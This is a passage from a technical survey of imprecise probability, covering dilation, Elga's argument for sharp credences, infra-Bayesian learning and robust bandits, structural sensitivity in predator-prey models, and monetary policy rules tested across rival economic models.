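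Walley accepted that someone who starts in complete ignorance stays there, but pointed out that someone who starts with a slightly narrower set of distributions can learn from evidence. If the third model's initial weight is at most 99%, the 100 runs reduce it to at most 0.9%, and the highest risk in the set falls to about 0.18%. Someone still has to justify ruling out initial weights above 99%. Another proposal is to discard distributions that gave the evidence a very low probability, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has fully worked out how to do this.

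Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2025) emphasize in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* that no single operation counts as "the" update for a credal set. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning with incomplete hypotheses, uses a different operation.

### Evidence that widens the set

Updating can also make a precise probability imprecise, whatever the evidence turns out to be. This is called *dilation*, and *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) was the first systematic study of it.

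Suppose that someone tosses a fair coin and, separately, a second coin that lands heads with an unknown probability β. The probability that the two coins match is ½β + ½(1 − β) = ½, whatever β is. Someone who has seen both coins then announces that they match. By Bayes' rule,

P(fair coin landed heads | match) = ½β / ½ = β.

If β could be anything from 0 to 1, an announcement that the coins match widens the probability that the fair coin landed heads from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval, which represents complete ignorance. An announcement that they don't match has the same effect, because the probability is then 1 − β, which has the same range.

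The philosopher Roger White considers this a decisive objection to imprecise probabilities. Learning that a fair coin matches a coin one knows nothing about seems to give no evidence about the fair coin. And if either possible announcement would lead to the range from 0 to 1, it seems a rational person should already have that range before hearing one.

James Joyce, another philosopher, replies that the announcement is highly relevant. For someone who knows that β is 90%, a match makes heads 90% likely, and the announcement is irrelevant only if β = 1/2. A match and a mismatch also lead to different sets with the same range, because a distribution that gives heads 90% after a match gives it 10% after a mismatch. The two average out to the original 1/2. Joyce's reply seems right for the coins as described. Pedersen and Wheeler take a middle position. They say the theory also allows a set in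 which the announcement leaves the range for the fair coin unchanged, so the dispute is about which set fits the example. They also point out that dilation can't occur if the two events are independent under every distribution in the set.

Dilation can still lead someone to pay to avoid information. Suppose a ticket costs 40 cents and pays $1 if the fair coin landed heads. Before the announcement, its expected profit is 10 cents, so someone who follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule buys it. After either announcement, the lowest expected profit is a loss of 40 cents, so the same person refuses it. Someone who foresees this would pay up to 10 cents not to hear the announcement. For someone with a single probability distribution, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) note in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that dilation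 conflicts with this result. Committing in advance to buy the ticket avoids the loss, but it means deciding to ignore the announcement.

In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele examine two other remedies: changing the update rule and allowing only credal sets that can't dilate.

### The case for precise probabilities

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person always has precise probabilities. Suppose someone thinks the probability of rain is between 10% and 80%, cares only about money, and knows that two bets are coming, one straight after the other:

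- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5, so it is irrational to refuse both. But the expected value of bet A ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10. A rule that lets people refuse any bet whose expected value might be negative therefore lets them refuse each bet in turn and give up a certain $5.

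Elga considers several ways to repair such rules. One is to bet according to the middle of the range, 45%. This makes a ticket that pays $100 for rain worth exactly $45, but if the evidence is too vague to fix the probability at 45%, it is strange for it to fix an exact price. Another is to narrow the range after each choice, but then putting on a raincoat would make a person more confident of rain. A third is to forbid refusing B after refusing A. Elga objects that B has the same consequences whether or not anyone offered A first, so someone who cares only about consequences should treat the two cases alike.

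The strongest reply is that Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule already gives the right answer for someone who thinks ahead. If that person has accepted A, accepting B guarantees $5, while refusing B leaves a possible expected loss of $5, so the rule requires accepting B. If the person has refused A, the rule requires refusing B too, for a total of zero. Someone who foresees both outcomes therefore accepts A and then B. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) concedes that the rule escapes the original argument, but notes that it sometimes requires paying to avoid information, as with the ticket on the fair coin.

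Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also defends imprecise probabilities against Elga's argument from two bets. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should Subjective Probabilities Be Sharp?*, go further and argue that its assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. Levi had already accepted that refusing both bets could be rational. Elga finds this implausible but admits he has no further argument against it.

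This dispute is about how people should choose, and it matters less for a proof that harm has probability at most 1% under every distribution in a set. Elga allows that two rational people with the same evidence may have different precise probabilities. If both of their distributions are in the set, both can accept the 1% limit even if they disagree about the exact probability of harm.

### Programs with unknown probabilities

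Working with large models requires software that tracks which probabilities are unknown and how they are connected. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) describes IMP, a small Haskell library. A program in IMP can toss ordinary coins with known probabilities and *Knightian* coins, whose probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. The program for Ellsberg's urn tosses an ordinary coin to decide whether the ball is red and a Knightian coin to decide between the other two colours.

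IMP turns each program into a *binary decision diagram*, a compact chart of yes-or-no questions that merges repeated parts. Existing software for ordinary probabilities does the same, then multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds the products for the paths that lead to a given outcome. IMP treats a Knightian coin as a variable with a free probability. The resulting formula is linear in each free probability when the others are fixed, so its highest and lowest values occur when each free probability is 0 or 1. With k Knightian coins, checking 2ᵏ combinations gives exact limits on the outcome's probability across the whole credal set.

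One of Liell-Cock and Staton's examples is a small interval Markov model of a robot that has to make two moves, each with a 60% to 90% chance of success. Checking the four combinations of lowest and highest chances shows that the robot succeeds at both moves with a probability between 36% and 81%. Sometimes an unknown doesn't affect the result. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and a host who knows where the car is opens another door that doesn't hide it and offers the contestant a chance to switch. Switching wins with probability exactly 2/3, no matter how the host chooses between the other two doors when neither hides the car.

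Each Knightian coin has a name, which determines whether two uses are the same unknown. Suppose a program first tosses a fair coin. After heads, a Knightian coin chooses between a score of 0 and a score of 10, and after tails, a Knightian coin chooses between 0 and −10. If both have the same name and choose 0 with probability q, the expected score is

½(1 − q)·10 − ½(1 − q)·10 = 0

for every q. If they have different names, the two probabilities can differ, and the expected score can be anywhere from −5 to 5. Treating one unknown as two is safe but can make the limits much too wide, as with the separate copies of p in parameter lifting.

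Naming the unknowns also lets two parts of a program run in either order without changing the result, provided they have no names in common. In the standard mathematical treatment of sets of distributions, the order of even unrelated parts can matter, because one unknown can depend on the outcome of another. *Compositional imprecise probability (2024)* develops the theory of named unknowns, and IMP implements it.

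Checking every combination is too slow when there are many Knightian coins, so IMP offers two faster methods. One searches for the worst combination by making gradual adjustments, but it can stop too early, so it can refute a safety claim but not prove one. The other calculates with whole intervals in a single pass. Its limits are always valid, but they can be too wide because the method doesn't always account for shared names. For the program with the fair coin, it gives −5 to 5 instead of exactly 0.

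The same name can appear in alternative branches of a program but not twice on one path. The compiler rejects a repeat on one path because it is unclear whether the programmer wants to reuse the first result or toss the same coin again. The tank's two messages require the second meaning, since they arrive separately but with the same unknown probability p. Giving them different names makes the limit too wide, as in parameter lifting. Using one Knightian coin to set p to either 0 or 1 for both messages yields a risk of zero, because it covers only mixtures of those two models. A programmer could include more values of p, but the result would still cover only those values and their mixtures.

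## Infra-Bayesian learning with incomplete hypotheses

A credal set describes what someone believes at one moment, but a learner that acts repeatedly also has to find out which description of its environment is right. A Bayesian learner starts with hypotheses that each give a probability for every observation after every course of action. It weights the hypotheses, updates the weights by Bayes' rule and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. *Realizability*, the assumption that the true environment is one of the hypotheses, is necessary for the strongest guarantees that the learner will eventually do almost as well as if it had known its environment from the start. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, requires only that one of the hypotheses be true, and a hypothesis can leave some of the environment's behavior unspecified.

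### Why the true environment may be missing

Realizability is plausible for a board game but not for the whole world. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Kosoy and Appel (writing as Diffractor and Vanessa) point out that the world contains the learner itself and may contain agents more complex than the learner. An exact hypothesis would have to include the computation the learner uses to evaluate its hypotheses. Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, adds that a learner that could predict its own next action could adopt the policy of doing the opposite. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, calls an environment *non-realizable* if the learner does not or cannot consider it possible at the outset.

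Two learners of equal ability can each make the other's assumptions false. Suppose Alice and Bob play rock-paper-scissors many times, and each assumes that the other picks moves with fixed probabilities. To exploit such an opponent, each has to watch and adapt, so neither plays with fixed probabilities and both assumptions are false. More generally, nobody has yet found a general and natural class of strategies that contains a strategy for learning to play well against all of its members. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe this difficulty, known as the *grain of truth problem*, in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*.

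A learner that does well under all its hypotheses can still do badly in a world that none of them describes. In one of Matolcsi's examples, a learner has a good action and a bad one, and in all its hypotheses each observation depends only on the latest action. It plays the bad action as long as its observations alternate between 0 and 1, and switches permanently to the good one when the pattern breaks. Under any of the hypotheses, the pattern has at most about a one in a thousand chance of lasting ten observations, so the learner loses almost nothing. But in a world where the observations always alternate, it plays the bad action forever.

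Matolcsi admits that this learner is contrived, but one that maximizes expected reward under a prior can fail too. Suppose the observations spell out, in Morse code, a promise that an action that loses reward now will bring more later. With certain priors, the learner takes the action, gets nothing in return, receives a new promise and repeats the mistake for a sizeable part of its life. It does this because the only hypotheses that predicted the message are those in which the promise is true.

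The usual alternative is *agnostic* learning, which assumes nothing about the environment and aims to do as well as the best strategy in a given set. Kosoy and Pathak report that this usually takes an impractical amount of experience in reinforcement learning.

### Letting an adversary fill in the rest

In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can describe the environment only partially. Diffractor and Vanessa's example is "every other bit is a 0", which gives no probabilities for the remaining bits. Such a hypothesis corresponds to the set of all environments in which it is true. The learner picks the policy with the best expected reward in the worst of these environments, as if an adversary, whom Diffractor and Vanessa call Murphy, chose whatever the hypothesis leaves unspecified. This worst-case expected reward is a guaranteed minimum, and the learner gets more if the actual environment is more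 favorable.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. The residents of one neighbourhood make a constant average number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. A hypothesis can give the total and leave the split open. The learner estimates the total from traffic counts and chooses the timings that minimise waiting times under the worst split.

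Each hypothesis is therefore a model class, and the learner has to find out from experience which of these classes contains the real environment.

### Weights, offsets and updating

Updating each distribution in a set by Bayes' rule can make a learner abandon a good plan. To prevent this, infra-Bayesianism adds two numbers to each distribution. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, call the result an *affine measure*. It consists of a probability distribution μ over possible histories, a weight λ and an offset b, neither of which is negative. If f is the total reward that each history brings, the affine measure gives it the value

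a(f) = λ·E_μ[f] + b,

where E_μ[f] is the expected reward under μ. With λ = 1 and b = 0, this is the ordinary expected reward. An *infradistribution* is a set of affine measures, and the value of f is the infimum of a(f) over the set, meaning its lowest value or the limit that the values approach from above. If every weight is 1 and every offset is 0, this is the lower expectation of a credal set.

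There are two ways to combine hypotheses. Suppose an action's expected reward is between 0.2 and 0.4 under one hypothesis and between 0.6 and 0.8 under another. A *classical mixture* averages the two worst cases, which with equal weights gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. A *Knightian mixture* pools both sets without weights, so the worst case is 0.2. A learner can use both at once, for example with classical weights between hypotheses and Knightian uncertainty inside each one.

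After an observation, let L equal 1 for histories that are consistent with it and 0 for the others. The update is

(λμ, b) → (λμ·L, b + λ·E_μ[(1 − L)·f]).

After an observation, the learner keeps only the histories that are still possible. It then adds to the offset the reward it would have expected from the excluded histories. Finally, it shifts and rescales all the values so that a constant reward of 0 is again worth 0 and a constant reward of 1 is worth 1.

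Diffractor and Vanessa explain the need for the offset with a fair coin. The learner sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty between two environments:

- In COPY, the reward is 1 for naming the side that the coin shows and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, the reward is 0.5 after tails whatever the learner says. After heads, it is 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

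If the coin lands tails, saying "tails" raises the reward in COPY without lowering it in REVERSE HEADS, so the learner plans to do that. If the coin lands heads and the learner forgets the tails branch, each reply earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the two replies look equally good. The update instead gives both environments a weight of 0.5, the probability of heads. COPY gets an offset of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 from the tails branch, and REVERSE HEADS gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

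| Reply after heads | Value in COPY | Value in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The learner should say "tails". The two replies have the same worst-case values as the two complete plans had before the toss, so the best reply now is the one that the best plan already contained. This compares only plans that don't randomize. Rescaling changes the worst cases to 0 and 0.5 but keeps their order.

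The offset also removes the reason to pay not to hear the announcement in the earlier example of dilation, where a 40-cent ticket pays $1 if the fair coin landed heads. Suppose the learner plans to buy the ticket whatever it hears, and then hears that the fair coin matches the one with the unknown probability β of heads. The excluded branch, where the coins differ, contributes ½(1 − β − 0.4) dollars, and buying now adds ½(β − 0.4), for a total of 10 cents whatever β is. Refusing leaves only the first term, which can be as low as −20 cents. The learner therefore buys the ticket as planned, so it loses nothing by hearing the announcement.

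This consistency requires the updated belief to depend on the reward function and on what the learner would have done in branches that never happened, neither of which Bayes' rule uses. If the set has only one member, the offset adds the same amount to every option, so the method leads to the same choices as Bayes' rule.

### Robust bandits

Kosoy has said that good learning algorithms matter more in practice than a neat update rule. The main results on learning use ordinary credal sets, without weights or offsets. These results concern *bandits*, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called *arms*, and no physical state carries over from one round to the next.

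In a *robust bandit*, a hypothesis h assigns to each arm x a credal set h(x) of distributions over outcomes. The learner knows the list of hypotheses and the reward r(x, y) for each arm and outcome, but not which hypothesis is true. In every round it picks an arm, the adversary picks any distribution from the true hypothesis's set for that arm, and the learner sees an outcome y drawn from that distribution. The adversary can take everything that has happened so far into account. The guaranteed value of an arm and the best guaranteed value under h are

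v_h(x) = min over P in h(x) of E_P[r(x, y)] and V_h = max over x of v_h(x).

*Regret* measures how far the learner falls short of a benchmark. For T rounds, it is

R_T = T·V* − E[total reward],

where V* is the best guaranteed value under the true hypothesis.

Aryal and colleagues use a case in which arm 1 pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Arm 2 has the better guarantee, so V* = 0.4. If the real probabilities are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, a learner that always picks arm 2 has no regret by this definition. The usual benchmark for adversarial bandits is the best single arm in hindsight, and by that standard the same learner has a regret of 0.3 per round.

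Kosoy calls this a "weaker notion of regret" and accepts it in exchange for a weaker assumption about the environment. The stronger notion can be unattainable. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) cites a proof that, in some robust Markov decision processes, regret against the best policy in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length.

The weaker benchmark still rewards learning, because several hypotheses can be true at once. If the list includes "arm 1 pays at least 30% of the time" and "arm 1 pays exactly 70% of the time", and both are true, the learner must earn about 0.7 per round to have low regret on each. The most favourable true hypothesis on the list therefore sets the guarantee.

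### How quickly a learner can reach the guarantee

Kosoy's 2024 thesis proves that regret grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors, for a large class of *linear* robust bandits. In this class, which includes the traffic light example, each hypothesis restricts an arm's average outcome through equations that are linear in the outcome and in the unknown parameters. If regret is proportional to √T, the average shortfall per round halves whenever the number of rounds quadruples.

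The restriction to equations excludes some natural safety claims. Kosoy notes that learners often do badly when they observe only reward and each hypothesis is just an inequality on the expected reward, such as "this arm earns at least 0.7 on average". In the traffic example, the city observes more than reward because it also counts the cars.

Appel and Kosoy improved the bound so that it grows linearly rather than quadratically with the number of unknown parameters. They also covered robust Markov decision processes that restart after every episode. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps each, regret is at most about H√(S³AT), whereas the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3).

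Appel and Kosoy's method works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has an imaginary bettor who bets against the learner's current forecast whenever the two conflict, and who makes money on average if the hypothesis is true. The algorithm sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can then keep winning forever, so the forecasts must eventually agree with every true hypothesis. Another bettor, who wins whenever the forecasts overstate the reward, is needed because a forecast of 0.9 agrees with "at least 0.7" even if the arm's reward is really 0.8. Appel and Kosoy don't offer a fast way to run the algorithm, so their result limits how much experience a learner needs but not how much computation.

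Kosoy and Pathak gave the first polynomial-time learner with √T regret for a case of this kind in October 2026. The possible arms and the possible outcomes must each form a ball, the reward must be linear, and the solution set of the equations must not be too close to tangent to the outcome ball. The learner summarizes the average outcomes it has seen in an ellipsoid and picks the arm that looks best under an optimistic reading of this summary. It repeats that arm until the average outcome strays too far from the ellipsoid, then enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. It does this only about log T times, adding about √T regret each time.

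An earlier version, which repeated each arm for a fixed number of rounds, had regret of about T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the improvement using Kosoy and Pathak's notes. No learner can do better than √T here, apart from logarithmic factors, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case.

Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a *simplex*, the many-dimensional version of a triangle, or letting the arms form a general polytope, a shape with flat faces. The simplex case is a serious limitation because the probabilities of a finite list of outcomes always form a simplex. In both cases, even finding the best arm for a known hypothesis is hard. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard.

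### The first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner in 2026. It stores only the corners of each set of affine measures, which is enough because the update is linear and creates no new corners. When the set has a single member, the learner behaves exactly like a Bayesian one.

In the example with two arms and interval probabilities, the infra-Bayesian learner always picks arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. A Bayesian learner needs a prior, and if it is certain of the wrong corner of the range, it picks arm 1, whose average reward may be only 0.3. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior also picks arm 2. Their own learner doesn't learn anything in this example, and would stay with arm 2 even if arm 1 kept giving higher rewards, because an adversary might be trying to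 lure it.

Another test was a version of Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take a closed box alone or together with an open box that holds $1. The closed box holds $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box pays 10α dollars on average and taking both pays 11 − 10α, so one box is better when α is above 55%. The program chose correctly on both sides of this threshold, but it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so this tested its decision-making rather than its learning.

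The most informative experiment has two arms that pay out 30% and 70% of the time, and the learner doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better arm also has a small chance of a catastrophic reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian learner has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky, while the Bayesian learners assign a probability to the world being risky.

| Worlds that are risky | Learner | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
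|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Regret here is relative to a policy chosen with knowledge of the true world. In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian learner did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a very wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its caution led to about 100 times the median regret because it hardly ever used the better arm.

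These figures show less than the paper's title suggests. The regrets imply that, in a risky world, each pull of the dangerous arm had a 1% chance of catastrophe, for an average loss of 10 against an average gain of 0.4. A Bayesian learner with no uncertainty about which arm gave more reward would avoid the dangerous arm if it assigned a risky world a probability above 4%. The infra-Bayesian learner's advantage depends on comparing it with a Bayesian learner whose prior is below that threshold. Both learners also had the true world among their hypotheses, so the experiment tested the effect of a bad prior, not the effect of a missing hypothesis, which is the problem that motivates the theory.

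The program handles only stateless problems with finite sets of outcomes and small sets of hypotheses. Aryal and colleagues note that its regret bounds still grow linearly with the number of rounds, unlike the √T bounds for robust bandits. They leave multi-step problems to later work.

### What has to be true

All these guarantees still assume that at least one hypothesis on the list is true, though it may be incomplete. In every round, whatever has happened before, the environment must stay within the set that this hypothesis allows. If one bit in a thousand breaks the rule "every other bit is a 0", the hypothesis is false and its guarantee no longer applies. "Every other bit is 0 with probability at least 99%" might still be true, but its guarantee is weaker. A hypothesis that allows everything is always true, but it guarantees only the worst possible reward.

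Critics have therefore objected that a learner whose list omits the truth doesn't know the real worst case either. Kosoy answers that a list is much more likely to contain a true partial description than a true complete one. One could start with a huge list of exact hypotheses, too complex to compute with, and simplify each by leaving out details. If the first list contained the truth, the second contains a partial description of it. This makes it easier to believe that the list contains a true description, but someone still has to decide which details to leave out, and any claim that remains could be false.

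Another objection is that it is strange to choose actions by their worst case. People might die of a stroke in the next few seconds, but they don't plan around that possibility. The theory's defenders reply that a hypothesis under which every action has the same result doesn't affect the choice. If a learner gives 5% weight to a hypothesis under which a meteor may kill it whatever it does, each action's value is 95% of its normal value plus the same constant, so the actions' order stays the same. This works only for a classical mixture. If the learner has Knightian uncertainty about the meteor, the worst case for every action is that the meteor kills it, and the learner picks whichever action does even slightly better in that case. The result depends on which uncertainties are given weights, and the theory leaves that decision to the designer.

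In 2023, Matolcsi called the general guarantees proved by then "pretty weak", though plausibly a step forward. The √T bounds proved since then give much stronger guarantees for linear bandits and for processes that restart.

Neither infra-Bayesian nor classical learning theory has a good account of *traps*, which are actions with irreversible consequences. Suppose one of two first moves leads to the best possible reward forever and the other to the worst, and the learner has no evidence about which is which. No policy can have low regret under both hypotheses, so the theory excludes such problems. Robust bandits have no lasting state, and Appel and Kosoy's processes restart after each episode, so neither result covers irreversible mistakes.

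## Uncertainty about the form of the equations

Infra-Bayesian hypotheses can leave any part of an environment unspecified. Ecologists and economists often have a narrower uncertainty, because they know which quantities affect each other but not the formula that connects them. For example, a predator eats more when prey are more plentiful, up to some limit, but no theory gives the exact curve. Changing the numbers in one formula doesn't show how the model would behave with a different formula.

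### Three feeding curves

Fussmann and Blasius (2005), in *Community response to enrichment is highly sensitive to model structure*, compared three formulas for this curve in a standard model of predators and prey:

dx/dt = x(1 − x/K) − f(x)·y and dy/dt = f(x)·y − 0.1·y.

Here x is the density of prey, y is the density of predators, and f(x) is how fast each predator eats. K is the density of prey that the food supply could support without predators, so more food means a higher K. The property is that the two populations return to their equilibrium after a small disturbance.

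| Curve | f(x) | Biological basis | Stable for K below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holling | 3.05x/(1 + 2.68x) | Time spent searching for and handling prey | 0.445 |
| Ivlev | 1 − exp(−2x) | Speed of digestion | 1.07 |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 0.99·tanh(1.48x) | None | 10.1 |

The curves differ by at most about 0.11 over the range used to fit them, from x = 0 to x = 4, and each levels off near 1. They would be hard to tell apart using noisy feeding data, yet the food levels at which the equilibrium becomes unstable differ by a factor of 23. Wyse, Martignoni and colleagues (2022), in *Structural sensitivity in the functional responses of predator-prey models*, found the same problem in a second model, where the thresholds were 5.55, 12.09 and 26.36.

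The reason is that stability depends on a small part of the curve. At equilibrium, each predator eats just enough to replace the predators that die, so the prey density x* satisfies f(x*) = 0.1. Let s be the slope of the curve at x*, divided by the slope of a straight line from the origin to the same point. The threshold is then

K = x*·(1 + 1/(1 − s)).

If the curve were straight up to x*, s would be 1 and the equilibrium would be stable at every K. If the curve flattens, each prey animal gets safer as prey multiply, which encourages booms and crashes. The three curves have s = 0.912, 0.948 and 0.993, so 1 − s is 13 times as large for the first as for the last.

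The equilibrium prey density is between 0.036 and 0.068 for all three curves, so a fit over densities from 0 to 4 is a poor guide to how closely they match near the equilibrium. Wyse and colleagues refitted the other two curves to Holling's between 0 and 0.1. The new thresholds are 0.445, 0.46 and 0.77, even though the highest feeding rates now range from 0.37 to 1.14. Curves that look very different can therefore give similar stability results if they match near the equilibrium.

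### Testing every curve near the data

Three formulas are still only a few-model check. In 2013, Matthew Adamson and Andrew Morozov introduced a method that tests every curve that fits the data and has a biologically reasonable shape. Adamson and Morozov (2014), in *Defining and detecting structural sensitivity in biological models*, extend it to more kinds of curve. For a feeding curve like those above, the conditions are that it:

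- starts at zero, rises and bends downwards throughout;
- bends no more sharply than a stated limit;
- stays within a distance ε of a curve fitted to the data.

Infinitely many curves meet these conditions, and no formula with a fixed number of parameters covers them all. But the stability of the equilibrium depends only on x*, f(x*) and the slope of f at x*. In the model above, f(x*) is always 0.1, so only x* and the slope are unknown.

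For each pair of values, Adamson and Morozov check whether any permitted curve has that slope at that equilibrium. Permitted curves bend downwards, so each lies below its tangent. They can't bend too sharply, so each also lies above a certain parabola that touches it at the same point. If the tangent falls below the permitted band around the data, or the parabola rises above it, no permitted curve exists. They prove that one does exist if neither happens and the tangent and parabola also leave room for the curve to start at zero. Each pair is stable, unstable or impossible. If all the possible pairs are stable, the equilibrium is stable for every curve in the class.

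Take all the curves within 0.07 of Ivlev's that bend no more sharply than Holling's does at its sharpest, where its second derivative is about −16.4. This class includes all three of the original curves. Ivlev's curve must be between 0.03 and 0.17 at x*, so x* is between 0.015 and 0.093. Since the curve starts at zero, the limit on bending gives

1 − s ≤ 16.4·x*²/(2 × 0.1) = 82x*²,

so the threshold is at least x* + 1/(82x*). In the permitted range this is lowest at x* = 0.093, where it is about 0.22. For any K below 0.22 that lets predators survive, the equilibrium is therefore stable for every curve in the class. At K = 0.5, it is unstable for Holling's curve and stable for the other two, so these assumptions don't settle the question.

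Without the limit on bending, a tiny wiggle could give the curve almost any slope at x* while keeping it within the band. Experiments rarely measure slopes well enough to justify a particular limit, so the modeller has to assume one. Adamson and Morozov also scan the pairs numerically, which in principle leaves gaps like those in a frequency grid. However, two unknowns are much easier to cover finely than 15.

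In one of Adamson and Morozov's examples, algae in a tank absorb a nutrient and are eaten by microscopic animals called rotifers. At one flow rate, the equilibrium is unstable whatever parameters the modeller puts into the usual formula for nutrient uptake, but the wider class contains many equally acceptable curves for which it is stable. Adamson and Morozov had changed the rotifers' maximum feeding rate from 2.25 to 1.95 because the model showed little sensitivity at the original value. The example therefore shows that varying parameters can mislead, but not how often it does.

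When a class contains both stable and unstable cases, the method can also measure how divided it is. If a fraction p of the class is stable, the *degree of structural sensitivity* is 4p(1 − p), which is 0 if all the cases agree and 1 if they split evenly. Calculating p requires a probability distribution over the pairs, and Adamson and Morozov (2020) leave open which one to use in *Identifying the sources of structural sensitivity in partially specified biological models*. They also extend the method to several unknown functions and estimate how much each contributes to the sensitivity, so that biologists know which to measure next.

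Some claims depend less on the formula. *Bifurcation analysis of the predator–prey model with the Allee effect* compares three formulas for another uncertain process. The possible kinds of behaviour were arranged the same way in all three versions, but with the other parameters fixed, the detailed diagrams could differ considerably.

The choice of property matters in the original model too. Barraquand (2022), in *No sensitivity to functional forms in the Rosenzweig-MacArthur model*, added strong random disturbances to both populations' growth. At K = 0.5, only Holling's curve makes the equilibrium unstable, but with this noise the populations swing widely under all three curves. The equilibrium pulls the populations back so weakly that each disturbance sets off another long series of oscillations. The formula therefore strongly affects whether the equilibrium is stable but hardly affects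 whether an observer would see large swings. Barraquand's result comes from simulating three curves, and other models may remain sensitive under strong noise.

The choice of equations can also affect people's decisions. In *Structural model sensitivity alters predictions and affects management decision-making ability*, Holt, Dwyer and Lester (2025) examine this problem in environmental management and warn that poor models can harm both ecosystems and people.

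### Interest-rate rules in rival models

Economists disagree about larger parts of their models, such as whether people set prices by looking ahead or by looking at past inflation, but a central bank still has to choose one policy. *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules Under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 1998) tested rules for setting interest rates in four models of the US economy. Simple rules that adjust the previous interest rate up or down worked nearly as well in the other three models as in the one they were designed for. More complicated rules typically did badly outside the model they were designed for.

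*The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 2003) used five models to test rules that respond to forecasts. Rules worked well across the models if they used inflation forecasts no more than a year ahead and also responded to current output. Longer forecast horizons were riskier, partly because they could leave a model with more than one possible path for the economy.

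All five models assumed that people form expectations rationally, using the model itself to make forecasts. The economist Thomas Sargent had already suggested that the agreement in such studies might come from the models being too similar. Levin and Williams (2003), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, therefore chose three models that differ more. In one, people look only ahead. In another, inflation and output depend only on the past. The third is a mixture. A policy's loss is a weighted sum of the variances of inflation, output relative to its sustainable level, and changes in the interest rate. The table gives the percentage by which each policy's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss in that model, with equal weights on inflation and output and half as much on interest-rate changes:

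| Policy designed for | Forward-looking model | Mixed model | Backward-looking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking model | 0% | 84% | Unstable |
| Mixed model | 144% | 0% | 68% |
| Backward-looking model | 49% | 32% | 0% |
| Lowest average loss | 26% | 15% | 12% |
| Lowest worst-case loss | 27% | 10% | 89% |

For comparison, by the same measure the actual US loss in the 1970s was about 125% higher than in the 1990s.

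The instability in the backward-looking model comes from how the rule treats the previous interest rate. The last two policies in the table, and simplified versions of the others, have the form

new rate = ρ·(previous rate) + (1 − ρ + α)·inflation + β·(output gap).

The best simple rule for the forward-looking model has ρ = 1.5, so each interest-rate increase leads to a larger one unless inflation or output falls. If people look ahead, the prospect of these increases restrains prices immediately, and the bank doesn't have to carry them out. The same rule makes the economy unstable if people look only at the past, because the prospect then has no effect and the increases go ahead.

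The rule with the lowest average loss uses ρ = 0.6 and does fairly well in all three models. The rule that minimizes the worst loss is less balanced. Even the best possible policy has a high loss in the mixed model, so this rule performs almost as well as possible there, but its loss in the backward-looking model is far above the minimum. If the bank cares about inflation and steady interest rates but not output, no simple rule does well in all three models. In that case, the policy designed for the forward-looking model has more than 30 times the minimum loss in the mixed model.

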